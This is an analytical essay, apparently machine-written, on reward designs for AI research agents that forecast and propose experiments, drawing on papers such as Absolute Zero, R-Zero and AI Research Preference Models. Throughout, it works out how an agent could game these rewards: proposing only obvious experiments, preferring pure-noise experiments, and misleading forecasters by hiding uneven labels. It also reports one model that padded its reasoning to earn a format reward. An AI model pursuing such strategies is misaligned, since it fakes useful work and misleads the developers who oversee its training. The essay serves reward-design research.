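As a compromise, the agent could propose many experiments and an outsider could pick at random which ones to run and score. This stops the agent from registering a hundred experiments and reporting only its ten best forecasts, but it doesn't stop the agent from proposing only experiments with obvious outcomes. If all hundred are like A, every possible sample has an expected average score of 0.99.

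A mixture doesn't help either. If a share f of the proposals are like A and the rest are like C, the expected score of a random sample is

0.99f + 0.84(1 − f)

which is also the expected average over all the proposals. The agent raises it by increasing f, just as it would without sampling. If 97 of the 100 proposals are obvious and three are informative, a random sample of ten will contain no informative experiment 73% of the time.

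The outsider could instead pick the proposals whose outcomes a reference forecaster rates as most uncertain. That works only if the agent has proposed experiments with uncertain outcomes, and rewarding it for accuracy gives it a reason not to. Random sampling is useful when the proposals come from another source, such as several research groups whose rewards don't depend on the forecasts.

### Predicting which research idea works better

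In the largest sets of assigned questions about AI research, the task is to predict which of two ideas will perform better. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of methods from conference papers, removed the results from their descriptions, and labeled the method that did better on most of at least three benchmarks as the winner. They trained a model on 6,000 pairs and tested it on another 1,585 that people had checked. Each test pair included an idea published after the model's knowledge cutoff in June 2024.

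The model saw each pair in both orders and had to pick the same winner both times, or its answer counted as wrong. Under this rule, a model that flips a coin each time would score 25%, and one that sticks to an arbitrary choice would score 50%. GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before training. After training on the past results, and with a system that searched older papers, it scored 77%. Training it to write out its reasoning before answering gave only 48%, perhaps because it learned from reasoning it had written when it could barely do the task.

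Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), five for each of five topics, and compared them with the system on 45 pairs. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%), and the majority vote of each topic's five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). Choosing the best expert on each topic with hindsight gave 27 (60%), so the system's lead over good individual forecasters may be small.

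The most demanding test used unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each one, and the system predicted whether it would beat a baseline. It was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Because every pair compared a new idea with an existing one, always picking the same side might also beat random guessing.

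Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. Each question named one benchmark, so a method could win on one and lose on another. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from about 20% to 77.1%, under the same rule about order. GPT-5, without this training, reached 61.1%.

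Assigning the questions didn't remove every way to game the reward. When Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and a format with visible reasoning, one model stopped writing any reasoning but still received the format reward. After they penalized responses shorter than 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before answering. Its predictions were still right 72.7% of the time. The model couldn't choose easier questions, but it could cut back on written reasoning, which the reward checked poorly.

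### Leaks and selection in question sets

Questions with known answers can reveal those answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and testing a model on that question in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knows the question was settled by 2025 can infer that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10% in another.

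Search tools can also leak answers. In one trial run of FutureSim, on the simulated date of January 30, an agent searched the web for the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. It found a page dated January 9 that listed the medalists from the February 8 race, because someone had updated the page without changing its date. Goel and colleagues used a frozen archive of news articles instead. Even a correctly dated page can hint at the answer if a modern search engine chose it. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "Wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently.

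The result of one experiment can reveal the result of another. A model trained on the result for a 7-billion-parameter network has a strong hint about the same test on a 1-billion-parameter network. The developer should therefore put related experiments all in the training set or all in the test set.

Whoever writes the questions also decides which kinds of knowledge are tested. Goel and colleagues started with more than 10,000 news articles and kept 330 questions, about 3%. They removed questions that models could already answer confidently from old information, which excluded many obvious events. They also removed questions that models still got wrong with full web access after the event, because the recorded answers might have been wrong. This second filter probably removed some errors, but it may also have removed events that were hard to find out about.

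Researchers usually publish a new method when it beats the older ones, so guessing that the new method wins could work well on any set of questions drawn from papers. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer or the older idea had won. They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialized idea, and tested 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a shortcut pointed to the right answer and 68.5% when it didn't. The system therefore relied partly on such features, or on something correlated with them, but it also did fairly well without their help.

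Wrongly recorded outcomes distort the incentive to be honest. If 5% of outcomes are recorded as their opposite, an agent that is 99% sure of an event should report about 94%, because that is how often the record will show that the event happened. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one method of generating questions automatically.

### Forecasting the agent's own experiments

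An agent trained on assigned questions should also be able to forecast the results of experiments it proposes, but this skill may not carry over. Mule and colleagues took a model that was 77.1% accurate on their original test set and tested it on 705 pairs from outside NLP, in fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry. It was right on only 45.7%. GPT-5's accuracy also dropped, to 46.0%, so the new pairs were probably harder. They included close results, while the original set had only pairs with clearly different scores. On Wen and colleagues' test set, which covers several areas of AI, Mule and colleagues' best model reached 67.5% without further training.

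An agent's own experiments are likely to differ from these sets in another way, because researchers often compare two versions of the same method, whose results are close, while the published pairs usually compare distinct methods. A model can also pick the winner 77% of the time without assigning lower probabilities to the picks that are more likely to be wrong.

The developer can test whether the agent's forecasting skill transfers to its own experiments by asking it to forecast the outcomes of a sample of them, without rewarding those forecasts, and comparing its accuracy with a reference forecaster's on the same events. As long as the results don't affect its training, the agent has nothing to gain by choosing experiments with obvious outcomes for this test.

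### Paying the proposer for forecasters' errors

The main drawback of assigning the questions is that nothing rewards the agent for choosing good experiments. It could become an excellent forecaster and still propose only experiments like A. Good forecasts help to rank candidates by expected information gain, as in Igoe and colleagues' system, but someone still has to propose the candidates. If the developer wants the agent to propose them, the proposals need a separate reward.

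One idea is to reward the proposer when other forecasters do badly, so that obvious experiments earn almost nothing. If the reward is the average Brier score of honest, well-informed forecasters, the proposer expects 0.0099 from A, 0.16 from C and 0.25 from B, so its best choice is B, the coin toss.

The proposer can earn even more by misleading the forecasters. If it hides the uneven labels in the earlier test-set example, and the forecasters give the nearly certain event only a 10% chance, their Brier score will be about 0.81, more than three times what the proposer could earn from noise.

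### Rewards for proposers in self-play

Self-play systems train one model, or one copy of a model, to write tasks and another to solve them. They have to keep the tasks from becoming either trivial or impossible. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a single model write short programs and then answer questions about them, such as what a program would print. The model attempts each task several times. If s is the share of correct attempts, the reward for proposing the task is

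1 − s if s is between 0 and 1

0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

In the system built by Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, a Challenger writes problems for a Solver, and there is no program to check the answers. The most common of the Solver's answers counts as correct. If s is the share of attempts that gave this answer, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|s − ½|

minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The table compares the two rewards for ten attempts, leaving out that penalty.

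| Share s | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao, Wu and colleagues describe their reward as favoring moderate difficulty, but their formula gives the highest reward to a task that the model solves only once. R-Zero's reward does peak in the middle, but it depends on how much the Solver's answers agree. A problem therefore earns nothing if the Solver always gives the same wrong answer, but 0.2 if it gives ten different wrong answers.

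Both systems improved their models without human-written tasks. Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average on coding and math tests from 40.2 to 50.4. R-Zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores by 6.49 points on math and 7.54 on general reasoning. But according to *Beyond Uncertainty* (Selvendran and Zhang, 2026), the share of R-Zero's majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, and the model got worse after the third. A research agent would avoid this particular problem because the experiment shows which answer is right.

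### When outcomes are random

Like the uncertainty weight, the self-play rewards don't distinguish between a task the model hasn't yet learned and one whose outcome depends on chance.

Suppose Absolute Zero's formula rewards a proposer for experiments, and ten forecasters each answer yes or no. On experiment B, five say yes and five say no, so s, the share who are right, is 0.5 whatever happens, and the proposer earns 0.5. On experiment C, the event has an 80% chance of occurring, and eight say yes and two say no. The proposer earns 0.2 if the event occurs and 0.8 if it doesn't, for an expected reward of 0.32. If all ten forecasters choose the more likely answer on C, s is either 0 or 1, and the proposer earns nothing. In both cases, the proposer earns more from B, which is noise, than from C, which is informative.

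Training would make this worse. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains search agents through self-play, relies on simple questions earning less as the solver improves, so that the proposer moves toward more complex ones. But forecasters never get better at predicting coin tosses, so experiments with random outcomes would still earn 0.5 after the reward for learnable experiments had fallen.

Absolute Zero, like the system Pu and colleagues studied, rejects a program if two runs print different outputs. For experiments, the developer has to repeat the run with new random seeds, because a second run with the same seeds will usually give the same result even if that result was luck. A coin toss like experiment B will give the same answer in two runs half the time, but in five runs only about 6% of the time. Experiment C should usually pass, if its outcome was uncertain mainly because nobody knew whether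 the regularizer worked. This check multiplies the compute each experiment needs, and it doesn't reject experiments whose results are repeatable but not worth knowing.

Another approach is to reward disagreement between models. Selvendran and Zhang used three solvers, two of them versions of the same model with different amounts of randomness. They added a bonus to R-Zero's reward that was 0 if all three agreed, 0.58 if one differed, and 1 if all three gave different answers. After one round of training, the solver did 1.34 points better on competition math than with R-Zero's reward alone, but 0.60 points worse on an easier test.

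Forecasters who answer yes or no will also disagree about coin tosses. If they state probabilities instead, well-calibrated forecasters will all say 50% for B and 99% for A, so neither experiment earns a bonus. They will differ on C if some of them have studied the existing model's failures and others haven't. A proposer could still create disagreement by wording its registration ambiguously, so someone else would have to restate the event before anyone forecasts it.

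Disagreement and uncertainty are also only indirect signs that an experiment is useful. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools, criticizes R-Zero's reward for measuring how uncertain the solver is but not whether a task would improve its tool use.

### Judging choices by the progress they produce

A more direct approach is to check whether the chosen experiments led to better results. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) studied this with an agent that writes and improves machine-learning programs. The agent keeps a tree of the programs it has tried. At each step, it takes the best one so far, writes a changed version, runs it and adds the result to the tree.

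Running a program is much slower than writing one, so Foster and colleagues had the agent write 15 candidates at each step and run only one. A language model, which they call a preference model, chose which one to run. It was given the scores of earlier programs and compared candidates two at a time in a knockout tournament. In a second version, another agent first spent up to five minutes running small pilot experiments, unless the step was only to fix a bug.

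They tested both versions on 20 tasks, with ten runs per task and 24 hours on one GPU per run. On their scale, 0 is the worst score any agent had achieved and 1 is the best published result.

| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average score after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Preference model, reading only | 0.711 |
| Preference model with pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best on validation data | 0.748 |
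| Running all 15 and keeping the best on test data | 0.759 |

The last two rows are benchmarks, because only the chosen candidate's running time counted toward the 24 hours. The preference model that only read the candidates achieved 42% of the possible gain over random choice on validation data, and pilot experiments raised this to 70%. Both versions reached the random agent's final score in about 15 hours. The evidence that they were better than random choice is fairly weak, though, because a run with either version had about a 59% chance of beating a random-choice run on the same task, and the confidence intervals only just excluded 50%.

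The pilot experiments were harmless here because the agent earned nothing for predicting a score. If it had been rewarded for forecasting the results, they would have counted as peeking. The pilots used up part of the 24 hours and slowed the agent's early progress, so it had a reason to run them only when the information was worth the time.

Foster and colleagues had found language models unreliable at predicting a candidate's score, so they had the preference model choose between two candidates instead. They developed it using 1,000 pairs of candidates from earlier runs. The better candidate in each pair was the one that led to the higher test score, counting all the later programs built on it. A candidate that did badly at first could therefore win if it was easy to improve. Three frontier models that only read the candidates picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time. With pilot experiments,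 accuracy was 79% after five minutes and 84% after four hours.

Foster and colleagues acknowledge that this way of judging is biased. The earlier agent built more often on programs that scored well immediately, so those programs had more chances to lead to a high score. A program that the agent abandoned early might have led to a higher score if the agent had built on it as often.

The preference models weren't trained on these outcomes, so the results show that better choices produce more progress, but not what would happen if progress became a training reward. Choosing A would earn a proposer little of that reward, since confirming that training works doesn't improve the best program. The proposer might still be rewarded for luck. If ten changes have no real effect and each measured score has a standard error of 1 percentage point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better on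 average. The developer should therefore measure progress again on data that wasn't used to make the choice.

A reward for progress also undervalues experiments that rule something out. If the regularizer in C fails, the best program stays the same and the proposer gets no reward, even if the result saves other researchers weeks of work. To reward that saving, the developer would have to track later projects that use the result, which takes longer and makes it harder to tell which experiment deserves the credit.
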